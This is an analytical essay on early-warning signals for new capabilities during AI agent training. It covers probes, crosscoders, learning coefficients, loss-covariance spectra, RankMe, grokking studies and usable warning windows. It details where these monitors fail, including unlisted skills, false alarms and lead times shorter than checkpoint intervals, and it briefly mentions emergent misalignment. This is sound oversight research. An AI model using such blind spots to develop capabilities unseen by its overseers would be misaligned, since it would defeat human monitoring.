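Suppose the ramp agent will learn 10 important skills over its training run. The team's list covers five of them, so C is 0.5, and the probes detect 80 per cent of those, so d is 0.8. The team gets an alarm for

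$$0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.4$$

or 40 per cent of the skills. It gets no alarm for six of the 10: five that were not on the list and one that the probes missed. Some of the four alarms may also come after the agent has started using the skill.

Better probes can't detect skills that are missing from the team's list. If the list covers 50 per cent of the skills and the probes detect 80 per cent of those, the team gets an alarm for 40 per cent of all the skills. Perfect detection would raise that share only to 50 per cent, while extending the list to cover 75 per cent of the skills would raise it to 60 per cent with the same probes. If a list covers between two and four of the six hide-and-seek strategies, the same 80 per cent detection rate gives an alarm for 27 to 53 per cent of them. That rate is an assumption, since none of the game-playing studies measured one, and it may well be too high.

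If ingredient probes responded to one in five of the skills not on the list, the ramp team would get an alarm for 50 per cent of the skills instead of 40. But such an alarm would show only that something about ramps had changed, and the same change might happen when no new skill was coming.

A simple percentage also gives every skill equal weight. The skills left off a list are the ones nobody expected, so developers are less likely to have prepared for them. Failing to detect one of those could matter more than failing to detect several that developers knew were possible.

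A team can estimate its coverage by fixing its list before a run and checking afterwards how many of the new skills were on it. One run may not give a useful estimate. If four of six new skills were on the list, a 95 per cent confidence interval for coverage would run from about 22 to 96 per cent, even if the skills were independent. The estimate will probably also be too high, because the team can't count skills it didn't notice, and it is more likely to notice the ones it was looking for.

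## Signals of change that need no list of concepts

A list of concepts drawn up in advance can miss skills like box surfing. A monitoring team can also first detect that something inside the network has changed and then try to find out what. Some methods extract new directions from the network's activations for people to examine one by one, while others summarise the whole network in a single number. None of these methods needs concept labels, but all depend on choices made beforehand that limit what they can detect.

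### Extracting new concepts from AlphaZero

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, searched AlphaZero for chess ideas that human players don't have. They began with positions where two versions of the program, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves. In each position, AlphaZero's tree search produces one line of play that it prefers and others that it rejects. The researchers assumed that it prefers a line because some concept is more present there, and that this concept corresponds to a direction v in the activations of one layer. They found v by solving

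$$\min_v \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-} \;\text{ for all } t \le T$$

where z_t⁺ is the list of activations t moves into the preferred line and z_t⁻ is the list at the same depth in a rejected line. Reversing the inequality finds concepts that AlphaZero tries to avoid. As written, a v made entirely of zeros meets the condition, so anyone building this has to require the difference to exceed some positive margin. Schut and colleagues compared the preferred line with several rejected ones that branch off at different depths, which makes it less likely that v reflects an accident of one line.

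Many of the resulting directions apply to only one position or correspond to a familiar idea, so the researchers filtered them twice. The first filter tested whether another network, the student, could learn the concept each direction represented. For the student, they used the latest AlphaZero checkpoint that agreed with the finished program's move in fewer than 20 per cent of the concept's example positions. They trained it to copy the finished program's move probabilities on some of the examples, then tested it on the rest. They compared it with a student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6 per cent of the directions.

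The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers recorded activations for 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games. They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct its direction more accurately from AlphaZero's set than from the human set, however many components they used. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the first filter and 17 or 18 would pass both.

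Four grandmasters then tried to learn some of the surviving concepts. They solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's preferred lines, and solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Their scores rose from 0 to 42 per cent, 33 to 58, 25 to 42 and 38 to 44. Each player had only 12 or 16 puzzles per stage. Together they solved 13 of 52 before studying the lines and 24 of 52 afterwards, and the fourth player improved by a single puzzle. No comparison group solved both sets without seeing AlphaZero's lines, and Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the puzzles may have varied in difficulty, so some of the gain could come from an easier second set.

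Putting a concept into words took work by experts. In one puzzle, AlphaZero advanced a bishop to provoke a pawn move and then pulled it back, while the grandmaster had moved the bishop straight to its final square. The pawn move weakens the opposing king's position, which lets White sacrifice its queen a few moves later and still come out ahead. The concept behind this puzzle also covers restricting the opponent's pieces and playing on both sides of the board, and it has no accepted name. To help interpret such concepts, the researchers mapped how they relate to labelled ones, such as control of space.

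A monitoring team could borrow the comparison between versions by looking for scenes where checkpoints 80 and 90 of the ramp run prefer different actions. But a different preferred action is already a change in behaviour, so this would help explain a new skill soon after it starts to form rather than warn of it. Schut and colleagues did not test whether their concepts appeared before the play that uses them, and they did not measure false alarms. The ramp agent also has no tree search, so the team might instead compare successful and failed attempts at the same scene, but there are no successful attempts for a skill that has not appeared.

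The same optimisation may be more useful when a team has labels. For simple facts about the pieces, the directions it found with as few as ten positions were often nearly as accurate as those found with all the data. This could help with rare concepts like "a ramp is squarely against a wall".

### One dictionary for several checkpoints

A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to express a list of activations as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. It learns these features without labels, and people then work out what each one responds to by looking at the inputs that activate it most.

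Separate dictionaries for two checkpoints are hard to compare, because feature 12 in one has no particular connection to feature 12 in the other. A crosscoder, a design that Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024, avoids this by learning one dictionary for several networks at once. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) describes its use on a model that learns a sequence of tasks, with one snapshot for each task. Every snapshot m processes the same input x and produces activations a_m(x). The crosscoder combines them into a single list of feature strengths,

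$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_m W_m a_m(x) + b\Big)$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. It then reconstructs each snapshot's activations using a separate set of directions d for that snapshot:

$$\hat{a}_m(x) = \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_{m,i} + c_m$$

Training reduces the reconstruction error plus a penalty, typically

$$\lambda \sum_i f_i(x) \sum_m \lVert d_{m,i} \rVert$$

The penalty grows with the length of each direction, so a direction shrinks towards zero in a snapshot that does not use the feature. The length of d_{m,i} therefore shows how strongly feature i is present in snapshot m. If a feature in the ramp run has lengths 0.02, 0.05 and 0.90 at checkpoints 60, 70 and 80, it probably formed after checkpoint 70. The team can then look at the scenes where the feature is most active. If nearly all of them show a ramp touching a wall, the team can tentatively name the feature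 without having thought of the concept beforehand.

A long direction shows that a feature is present, but the network may not be using it. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) therefore also estimates how much each feature contributes to a language model's performance on a task at each checkpoint, as a share of the feature's total contribution across the checkpoints compared. The study fits crosscoders to pairs and triplets of Pythia checkpoints. In a triplet taken after 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion training tokens, one feature responds to the token "-ans". Its shares are 0.53, 0.33 and 0.15, so it mattered most at the earliest of the three checkpoints. Early features tended to respond to specific tokens, and later features were more abstract. The researchers could not interpret some of the features.

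These crosscoders analyze training retrospectively, and their checkpoints are too far apart to show whether a feature appeared before a skill. Pythia models train on about 300 billion tokens, so nearly the whole run lies between the second and third checkpoints of that triplet. Crosscoders were also harder to fit when the checkpoints were further apart. Replacing activations with their reconstructions usually increased the model's loss by less than 0.2. When the checkpoints were far apart in training, the increase was about 0.35 and more of the dictionary went unused.

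A team watching a live run would have to fit a new crosscoder for each new checkpoint, because the old dictionary has no directions for that checkpoint. The team would also have to choose the inputs. If none of the scenes contains a ramp near a wall, the dictionary will have no feature for ramps touching walls. Contribution scores require a task on which to measure performance, and nobody knows which task to use for an unplanned skill. The lengths of the directions are more useful here because they don't require a task.

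### The local learning coefficient

The simplest kind of alarm would be a single number that changes when the network reorganises. One candidate is the local learning coefficient, λ, from singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of learning. Let V(ε) be the volume of parameter settings near the network's current ones whose loss is within ε of the current loss. λ measures how quickly this volume shrinks as ε does. For small ε, and leaving out a slower-changing factor, V(ε) is proportional to ε^λ. Halving ε therefore leaves a quarter of the volume if λ is 2, but only about a thousandth if λ is 10. A low λ means that many small changes to the parameters barely affect the loss, which researchers interpret as a simpler solution.

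Nobody can measure this volume directly in a large network. The usual estimate comes from letting the parameters wander at random close to their current values w* and recording how much the loss L rises on average:

$$\hat{\lambda} = n\beta\big(\mathbb{E}[L(w)] - L(w^*)\big)$$

where n is the number of training examples and β controls how far the wandering parameters can climb to a higher loss. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* applies this method to its smallest transformer, which has 405,000 parameters. The sampler takes 500 steps from each checkpoint, and the estimate uses the average loss over the last 400. This takes about 11 seconds.

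The coefficient changed at the same time as behaviour and gave no distinct earlier signal. According to the same paper, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) found that its transitions coincided with behavioural changes in a small transformer trained on language. The paper also reports that Cullen and colleagues (2026) found that the coefficient tracks but does not predict grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later begins to answer new ones correctly. The coefficient could still change before behaviour in other settings, but these three results, all from small networks, give no reason to expect that. On the same small transformer, RankMe, a measure of how many dimensions the activations occupy, did change before the harder skills appeared.

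The coefficient would be harder to measure for an agent than for a language model, because it depends on a loss over a fixed dataset and an agent collects new data as it learns. The team would have to choose a fixed set of recorded episodes, define a loss on them, and choose settings for the sampler.

### Losses that begin to move together

The next signal uses the errors that a model makes on individual examples. Hennick and Corlouer, in *From Density Matrices to Phase Transitions in Deep Learning*, reason that a new capability affects many examples at once, so the model's losses on those examples should start to rise and fall together. The LessWrong post *early warning signals for capabilities during training* explains how to look for this. The team picks a fixed set of examples, records the loss on each one at regular intervals during training, and keeps a sliding window of recent values.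 From the window it calculates the covariance

$$C_{ij} = \mathrm{Cov}\big(\ell_i, \ell_j\big)$$

for every pair of examples i and j, where ℓ_i is the loss on example i. The eigenvalues λ_1 to λ_n of this matrix (unrelated to the learning coefficient) measure how much the losses fluctuate along each independent pattern. Two summaries follow:

$$\text{SHC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (\lambda_i - \bar{\lambda})^2 \qquad \text{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

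The spectral heat capacity (SHC) is the variance of the eigenvalues and is used as the warning signal. The participation ratio (PR) is roughly the number of patterns that matter. If the losses on four examples fluctuate independently by the same amount, the eigenvalues might all be 1, so SHC is 0 and PR is 4. If the losses then start to move together and the eigenvalues become 3.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, SHC rises to 2.43 and PR falls to about 1.2.

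Hennick and Corlouer prove that SHC gives early warning of one type of change, which physicists call a second-order transition. Imagine a ball in a bowl that is slowly becoming flatter. After a small push x, the ball returns according to

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -kx$$

where k is the curvature of the bowl, so the return takes a time of about 1/k. As k falls from 0.1 to 0.01, this time grows from 10 steps to 100, and the same random pushes produce larger swings. The swings therefore grow before the ball rolls away. In a first-order transition, the system jumps into a different bowl while the first is still steep, and nothing needs to flatten beforehand. Some sudden skills may form this way, although the post reports that SHC still rose early for one such transition in deep linear networks, which are simple enough to analyse mathematically.

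The researchers tested the method on deep linear networks, grokking, the formation of induction heads (parts of a transformer that continue a repeated sequence) and emergent misalignment, where training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly more generally. According to the post, the signal came early in nearly every setting without tuning. In all four, however, the researchers already knew where the transition was and checked where SHC spiked relative to it. This design can show whether SHC spikes before a transition, but not how often it spikes when no transition follows. The post gives neither lead times nor a false-alarm rate. A commenter also asks whether the largest eigenvalue would separate from the rest while a model learned a skill gradually, which would make the signal less specific to sudden changes.

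The method uses a list of examples instead of a list of concepts, and the post acknowledges that the examples are hard to choose. If none of them exercises the new skill, none of their losses will change. A random sample seems to be enough in simple settings but probably won't be in larger ones.

For an agent, the team also has to choose what to use as the loss. It could use how unlikely the agent is to take the correct action in each scene, but this requires knowing which action is correct. It could instead use the error in the agent's prediction of future reward, which doesn't. Recording either only requires running the network forwards, so the ramp team could take a reading every million steps, which gives 50 between checkpoints. If it took readings only from saved checkpoints, a window of 20 would span a full day of training.

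*Spectral Edge Dynamics* (2026) applies a similar idea to the parameters. It collects recent parameter updates and looks for a gap between the few directions in which the network is moving most and the rest. It measures the gap as σ_k/σ_{k+1}, the ratio of two consecutive singular values, each of which measures movement along one direction. In a language model with 51 million parameters, the ratio rose, levelled off and collapsed, and the main shift coincided with a plateau in the loss. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) tested the idea on six runs that grokked and six control runs. The ratio reached only about 2 to 6, without the large spikes that the theory predicts for models with around 100 million parameters. The theory may still hold at that size, but a team with a small agent can't rely on seeing a spike.

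### When activations can split into clusters

Yang (2026), in *Feature Lottery?*, proposes a signal based on how far a network's activations have spread out. He attaches a clustering model to one layer, with 10 movable centres and a learned precision β, which is high when the model expects activations to lie close to a centre. The clustering model doesn't affect the network's training. At first all the centres sit together at the average activation. A small move that separates them along a direction with variance σ² meets a resistance of

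$$\frac{\beta}{K}\left(1 - \beta\sigma^2\right)$$

where K is the number of centres. When this becomes negative, the centres fit the data better apart than together. The direction with the greatest variance reaches that point first, which gives the critical precision

$$\beta_c = \frac{1}{\sigma_{\max}^2}$$

If the largest variance is 4, β_c is 0.25. The signal is the ratio β/β_c, and Yang treats a concept as having emerged when the ratio passes 1.

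He tested it on grokking, using a small transformer that learns to add numbers modulo 97. In the main setup, the ratio passed 1 at about step 37, and the network generalised at about step 8,900. The network didn't memorise its training examples until around step 250, so the crossing preceded memorisation as well as generalisation. Three control runs omitted weight decay, which steadily shrinks the parameters and helps grokking. In these runs, the ratio passed 1 at step 36 and eventually rose higher than in any run that grokked, yet none had generalised by step 50,000. An alarm based on the crossing would therefore have predicted generalisation in every run, including these three.

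The controls might have generalised eventually, since runs with very weak weight decay took about 147,000 steps to do so. The crossing does not indicate when a skill will arrive, because it happened at almost the same step whatever the weight decay, while the wait for generalisation varied more than 16-fold. Yang argues that the ratio and the weight decay together can predict the timing, using a curve in which the wait is proportional to the weight decay to the power −1.23. But the ratio is past 1 in every run, so the forecasts differ because of the weight decay, which the developer chose, and a curve fitted to completed runs. One fitted value is also about a quarter too low, at 65,000 steps against an actual 88,000.

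A second experiment used DINO, a method that trains an image network without labels by having it match a slowly updated copy of itself. When Yang removed one of the method's safeguards, the ratio moved away from that of a healthy run by epoch 2 (the second pass through the data). Accuracy at grouping images by class did not fall behind until epoch 10. Shrinking the training batches changed the ratio just as early, but that network ended up more accurate than the healthy one, at about 70 per cent compared with 55. Yang ran each condition once, chose the thresholds after seeing the results, and leaves measuring false alarms to future work. Yang's comparison also requires a healthy run as a reference, which an open-ended run lacks because its tasks depend on what the agent has learned.

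In some networks the ratio starts above 1, so there is no crossing to observe. This happens in the Pythia model that Yang studied because its activations vary about 380 times as much along their main direction as they do on average. An agent built on a pretrained model, like SIMA 2, might also start above 1.

For the finding in the paper's title, Yang trained a sparse autoencoder on a frozen language model and measured how consistently each feature responded to one part of speech. After 5 per cent of the training, Yang's most consistent tenth of features went on to score 0.82 at the end, compared with 0.47 for the least consistent tenth. This could help a team decide early which features to examine, but it doesn't show when a model acquires a skill, because only the autoencoder was being trained.

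### Changes in the tasks

A label-free signal could have moved before box surfing appeared, even if no one had thought of that behavior. But the team would have known only that something had changed, and in open-ended training something is always changing. When the task generator moves from flat worlds to worlds with cliffs, the agent's parameters adapt whether or not a new skill is forming. Yang's DINO results show how sensitive such a measure can be to changes in the training setup. When he stopped the copy's slow updates partway through training, the logarithm of the ratio jumped by 1.9 within a single batch. When he reduced the batch size, it shifted by 0.5 after 25 batches. A shift of tasks could plausibly have a similar effect. In XLand, all these measures could also jump whenever the system overwrote an agent's parameters.

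Suppose the ramp run has 30 noticeable shifts in tasks, and a label-free signal jumps after 20 of them. It also jumps before eight of the agent's 10 important skills appear. The team gets alarms for twice as many skills as it did with its list of 40 concepts, but only eight of the 28 alarms (29 per cent) concern a new skill, and the team can't tell from those alarms which skill is about to appear.

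Using fixed test inputs helps only a little, because the new tasks still change the parameters. The team can also log when the tasks shift and learn how large a jump usually follows, but it could then easily dismiss a skill that forms because of a shift. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* suggests the more detailed check of following each feature's direction from one task to the next. If old features have only grown, shrunk or rotated, the agent may just be adapting. A feature with no counterpart in earlier checkpoints deserves a closer look.

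Because the checkpoints are saved, the team can use a signal that takes little compute to choose which ones to compare, then fit a crosscoder only to those. If the team can name a new feature that the crosscoder finds, it can write a labelling function for that concept and run an ordinary probe on all the earlier checkpoints to find when the change happened. The agent may already have the skill by then, but the team can add the concept to its list for the rest of the run and for the next one.

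## Sudden emergence and the time left to act

An internal change gives useful warning only if it happens early enough for a team to respond before the skill appears. Many skills seem to appear suddenly, after a long period in which the test score barely moves. A flat score can hide steady improvement, either because of how the score is calculated or because changes inside the network don't yet show in the model's behavior. It could also mean there is nothing to detect beforehand.

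### Jumps created by the metric

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, examined claims that language models suddenly gain abilities as they get bigger. Suppose a model gets each token of an answer right with probability p, and the answer has L tokens. If the errors are independent, the chance of getting the whole answer right is

$$\text{accuracy} = p^L$$

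For a five-token answer, raising the probability of getting each token right from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9 raises the accuracy of the whole answer from 3 to 17 to 59 per cent. Steady progress on each token therefore looks like a plateau followed by a jump. Small test sets exaggerate the effect, because a model whose true accuracy is 0.1 per cent will usually score zero on 100 questions.

When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored the GPT-3 family's arithmetic answers by the number of wrong tokens, the jumps in performance became smooth improvement. Testing with more questions showed that even the smallest models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, more than 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing metrics, exact match and multiple choice.

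They compared models of different sizes, not checkpoints of one model, but the same arithmetic applies during training. If the ramp agent has to get five actions right in a row to cross a wall, it passes half of its test worlds only when it gets each action right about 87 per cent of the time. At 70 per cent it still fails five worlds in six. The ramp team could log each part separately, such as reaching a ramp, grabbing it and pushing it to a wall. This adds almost no overhead and may show progress long before the pass rate does.

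Some jumps in capability remain even when measured with a continuous metric. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compares models that differ only in their random seed, scoring each by its largest loss on any single token. This score is continuous, yet the results still fall into separate clusters. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise finds that continuous metrics smooth out some jumps but not others.

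A smooth metric can also rise long before a model can do anything useful. In *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, the average log-probability of the correct answer passed the midpoint of its rise 3 to 15 times earlier than accuracy passed 50 per cent. At that midpoint, accuracy was typically between 0 and 15 per cent. A team can use the smooth metric as an early sign but should still define the event by what the agent can do.

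### Hidden progress in parity learning and grokking

In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) studied a task in which partial knowledge does not improve accuracy. Each input is a string of n values, each +1 or −1, and the correct output is the product of k of them. The network has to work out which k. With n = 50 and k = 3, there are 19,600 possibilities, and a guess that includes two of the three right positions predicts no better than chance. Most of the networks stayed near 50 per cent error for a long time and then quickly solved the task.

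From the outside, this looks like a random search that eventually gets lucky. But a random search would sometimes succeed almost immediately, and in a million trials no network did. Barak and colleagues found that the gradient, which determines how training changes the weights, differs slightly between the relevant and irrelevant positions from the start. Training gradually amplifies this difference. For a simplified network, they prove that

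$$\frac{T(0.49)}{T(0)} \ge 1 - O\big((n')^{1-k/2}\big)$$

where T(ε) is the time needed to bring the error down to ε, n′ is n/k, and k is at least 3. For large n′, the network therefore spends nearly all of its training time with an error of at least 49 per cent.

The weights show the progress that the error hides. The researchers tracked the largest change in any weight since the start of training,

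$$\rho_t = \max_i |w_{t,i} - w_{0,i}|$$

and found that it grew steadily through the plateau, in a way that distinguished real learning from training on noise. In open-ended training, where the weights are always moving, this measure would say little about any one skill.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found more specific measures for grokking. They trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, using 30 per cent of all possible pairs. It soon memorised those pairs but could not answer new ones reliably until around epoch 10,000. By taking the finished network apart, they found that it treats numbers as angles. To add a and b, it gives each possible answer c a score close to a weighted sum of

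$$\cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big), \qquad w_k = \frac{2\pi k}{113}$$

over five values of k. Every cosine equals 1 at the correct answer, while at wrong answers they tend to cancel out.

The researchers then applied two measures to earlier checkpoints. Restricted loss is the network's loss when only those five frequencies contribute to its output. Excluded loss is its loss on the training pairs when those frequencies are removed, so it rises as the network comes to rely on the angle method for pairs it had memorised. From epoch 1,400 to epoch 9,400, excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, while the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat. Test loss dropped only after epoch 9,400, as weight decay removed the memorised solution, so the angle method had been forming for about 8,000 epochs before the drop.

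Nobody could have calculated either measure during this run, because both require the frequencies that the finished network uses. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, researchers usually derive a progress measure from the finished mechanism and then apply it to earlier checkpoints. Nanda and colleagues also say that they have no general way to predict when the jump will come. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) offers one reason for the difficulty. In the simple model it analyses, leftover fitting to irrelevant features can delay the rise in test accuracy, or prevent accuracy from ever reaching a chosen level, even when the network has almost finished learning the useful feature.

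The lead time also depends on the training settings. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* measured how much the order of training updates matters on two language-like tasks. This measure rose before grokking at every learning rate tested, but the lead time varied with the learning rate. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) found a median lead of 975 steps for induction heads in small transformers, and halving either the learning rate or the batch size increased the lead by a factor of about 2.3. The ramp team would need to measure lead times on its own runs.

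### Probes ahead of behaviour on eight tasks

All of this concerns networks that learn one task, but Jayadev Billa's preprint *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* follows six transformers as each learns eight tasks at once. The tasks are copying, reversing, comparing, parity, sorting, addition, modular arithmetic and multiplication, each at three levels of difficulty. The models have 405,000 to 151 million parameters, and Billa saved between 117 and 256 checkpoints of each. He counted a skill as acquired at the first of at least three consecutive checkpoints with 50 per cent accuracy or more. By this criterion, the models acquired 142 of the 144 combinations of task, level and model.

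At each checkpoint of the five smaller models, Billa fitted linear probes to predict the correct output token from the final layer. Just before a model learned a task, its probe typically predicted most tokens correctly, although more than half of the model's own answers were wrong. In the model with 7.4 million parameters, the probe for copying had an accuracy of 0.76 when the model's own was 0.00.

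These two figures don't measure the same thing. The probe gets credit for every correct token, while the model has to get the whole answer right. This is the metric problem again, and it accounts for much of the gap on some tasks:

| Task and model size | Model's accuracy | Probe's accuracy | How much of the gap could be an artefact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying five digits, 7.4M | 0.00 | 0.76 | Some: 0.76⁵ is 0.25, which is still well above 0 |
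| Adding two-digit numbers, 405K | 0.43 | 0.75 | Nearly all: 0.75 per digit gives 0.42 to 0.56 for a two- or three-digit sum |
| Parity of six bits, 405K | 0.49 | 0.87 | Nearly all: guessing "odd" or "even" and spelling the rest correctly gets about 0.86 of the letters |
| Comparing two-digit numbers, 25.2M | 0.00 | 0.97 | Possibly all: the model acquired the task by step 100, so the probe was fitted at step 0, on an untrained network |

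The calculations for copying and addition assume independent errors, and the parity calculation assumes that the probe was scored on every letter. Billa acknowledges the difference in scoring and warns that probes can do well on untrained networks. Copying still gives the clearest evidence that the network held information it was not yet using. But the model learned to copy at step 400, so the comparison comes from step 300, and the gap closed within 100 steps.

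Billa ran probes at 1,130 checkpoints, but the main comparison covers only the last checkpoint before each skill appeared. To estimate lead times, someone would have to find when each probe's score first rose clearly above its score on the untrained network. The code and data are public, so this would take little work.

### RankMe and the early collapse

The preprint's main candidate for a warning signal is RankMe, which estimates how many dimensions a set of activations occupies. For each task, Billa collects the final layer's activations on 200 examples and calculates their singular values σ_i, which measure how far the activations extend along each independent direction. Then

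$$\text{RankMe} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \bar{\sigma}_i \log \bar{\sigma}_i\Big), \qquad \bar{\sigma}_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j}$$

If four directions have equal singular values, RankMe is 4. If one direction has 97 per cent of the total and the other three have 1 per cent each, RankMe is about 1.2. The calculation takes roughly a second per checkpoint on the smallest model.

RankMe fell sharply early in training and then recovered. For modular arithmetic, it fell to about 2 in models of every size. This fits the finding of Nanda and colleagues that networks do this kind of sum with angles, because a circle needs two dimensions. For multiplication, the low point was higher in larger models. RankMe fell the most in the layers nearest the output in all 32 combinations of task and model that Billa checked.

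Billa counts the collapse as a precursor if RankMe reaches its lowest point before the model learns the task. For the three hard tasks (addition, modular arithmetic and multiplication), the lowest point came first in every model at the middle level of difficulty, and again with two other random seeds. Easy tasks often came without warning because the models learned them during the collapse.

This perfect record is weak evidence that the collapse predicts new capabilities. The collapse happened between steps 200 and 1,000 for every task in every model, so it preceded anything the models learned later. The hard tasks are by definition the ones that took longer, and no model learned any of them at the middle level before step 2,600. An alarm set to go off at step 1,000 of every run, with no measurement of the network, would have had the same perfect record. In the preprint's count of all three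 levels of difficulty, the rate falls to 89 per cent in two of the larger models, presumably because they learned the easiest multiplication problems by step 900.

RankMe doesn't show when a model will learn a skill either. The model with 1.8 million parameters learned the three levels of multiplication at steps 1,200, 5,400 and 54,000, all after a collapse in the same early period. Early RankMe values separated hard tasks from easy ones, but within each group they predicted the order of learning no better than chance. Billa accepts this limit and argues that RankMe shows whether a capability will emerge.

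To test that, we need cases where the capability never appeared. The smallest model didn't learn the hardest level of multiplication in 100,000 steps, and the preprint leaves this case out of the precursor rate. It reports a collapse on all eight tasks in all six models, so this model's activations for multiplication collapsed too, but it gives no separate result for the hardest level. An alarm based on the collapse would almost certainly have been false. A network of that size can learn the skill, since a copy whose output layer Billa froze for the first 1,000 steps did so at step 84,000.

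The Pythia language models provide a clearer case. Billa tested them on logical deduction, working out an order from several clues. In the model with 2.8 billion parameters, RankMe was lowest at step 32 and recovered by step 1,000. The model's accuracy was zero until at least step 10,000, 24 per cent at step 50,000 and 50 per cent at step 143,000. The preprint reports a lead of about 49,000 steps, apparently counting from the recovery to the 24 per cent result. RankMe collapsed at the same step and to a similar level in the model with 410 million parameters, even though that model's accuracy peaked at 28 per cent and then fell to 4 per cent.

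### Skills an agent has to stumble on

Billa's models received the right answer to every training problem. In reinforcement learning, the agent has to find a rewarded action before training can strengthen it. This alone can make a skill appear suddenly. Let p be the probability that the ramp agent tries to cross a wall by ramp, Δ the extra reward it gets by doing so, and η the learning rate. In the simplest model, with two choices and no noise, following the gradient of expected reward gives

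$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \eta\,\Delta\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

At first, p grows very slowly because the agent rarely makes the attempts it would learn from. If p rises from 0.1 to 50 per cent, it spends 89 per cent of that time below 1 per cent and about 1 per cent of it between 10 and 50 per cent. The curve looks like a sudden jump even though nothing new has formed inside the network.

In this model, simply counting ramp crossings gives useful warning. If the whole rise takes 3 billion steps, p passes 1 per cent about 320 million steps before it reaches 50 per cent. Probes would have to give earlier warning than that to improve on the count.

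Real training is noisier, and the skill may never take off. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, studied this with small language models that play text puzzles. A key usually opens a chest, but in a few games the lock has changed and only another tool, such as a hammer, works. The models had to learn to switch tools after the key had failed a few times. Training gave them groups of N attempts at the same problem and reinforced the attempts that did better than their group's average. A group can therefore teach switching only if at least one attempt switches and wins. If q_g is the chance that a single attempt at problem g does so, the expected number of successful groups is

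$$E = \sum_g \big[1 - (1-q_g)^N\big]$$

This number, calculated before training, predicted how often runs would learn to switch. With about 10 expected successful groups, one run in ten learned to switch. With 35, half did, and with 80, nine in ten did. Nearly every run learned to switch on either all nine test rules or none. In one run, the model became 93 percentage points more likely to switch on a rule for which it had never tried the alternative during training, so a log of its behaviour on that rule would have given no warning.

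Rare actions can also become rarer before they become common. When the switch appeared in 1 of 232 decisions or fewer in the original training data, none of 90 runs learned it, and reinforcement learning reduced its already small probability by a quarter to a half. With four to eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch when it appeared in 1 of 232 decisions. So the ramp team can't conclude from a decline in ramp-pushing that the agent will never learn to use ramps.

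A first success is also a poor early warning of a new capability. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) tested agents on a task where the reward lies at the end of a chain of correct moves. When the chain had 14 moves, one standard algorithm found the reward in 12 of 15 runs, but its success rate at the end of training was zero.

In open-ended training, the stream of tasks can itself trigger a jump. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues kept the number of groups fixed and had the model practise fewer problems more often. The share of runs that made the jump rose from 6 in 10 when each problem was seen once to 10 in 10 when each was seen 32 times. A generator that happens to produce many similar worlds could have the same effect. It could also supply missing intermediate steps. *DISCOVER* (2025) picks intermediate goals that are achievable, new to the agent and relevant to the final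 task. With this method, agents solve much harder problems than with earlier exploration methods.

For example, suppose an agent must make five moves in a row to cross a wall by ramp. If it makes each move by chance one time in ten, it will succeed in one episode in 100,000. With episodes of 500 steps, that is about one success between two checkpoints of the ramp run. Then the generator starts giving the agent tasks about moving objects, and it masters the first three moves. Now it succeeds in one episode in 100, or about 1,000 times between checkpoints. The skill could go from almost absent to common between one checkpoint and the next.

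An agent's progress also changes what it practises. Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019) show in *Ray Interference* that because a reinforcement-learning agent generates its own data, it can get stuck on a series of plateaus and learn one thing at a time even when learning several together would be better. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) observed similar stages in a gridworld agent in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*. At each stage, the agent's shortfall from the best possible reward dropped sharply while the local learning coefficient rose, so here too the coefficient gave no separate warning.

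### The usable window

The usable window is the part of the lead time that remains once the team has a confirmed result. In hours,

$$W = L - s - c - k$$

where L is the lead that a continuously running probe would give, s is the longest wait for the next checkpoint, c is the wait for another checkpoint to confirm the result, and k is the time needed to run the probes and their controls.

In the ramp run, a lead of 300 million steps is 7.2 hours and checkpoints are 1.2 hours apart. If computation takes 1 hour, the window is

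$$7.2 - 1.2 - 1.2 - 1 = 3.8 \text{ hours}$$

A lead of 100 million steps is only 2.4 hours, so the window is

$$2.4 - 1.2 - 1.2 - 1 = -1 \text{ hour}$$

and the agent has the skill an hour before the team can confirm the alarm. The window closes at a lead of about 142 million steps. These figures are for an internal change that happens just after a checkpoint. On average the wait for the next one is half as long, which adds 0.6 hours.

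Probes may give only a short warning before a capability appears. DeepMind's XLand agent learned to lure another player in 100 million steps when it practised nothing else, which is less time than the ramp team needs. In Sokoban, representations and behaviour improved at about the same time, so the warning time could have been close to zero.

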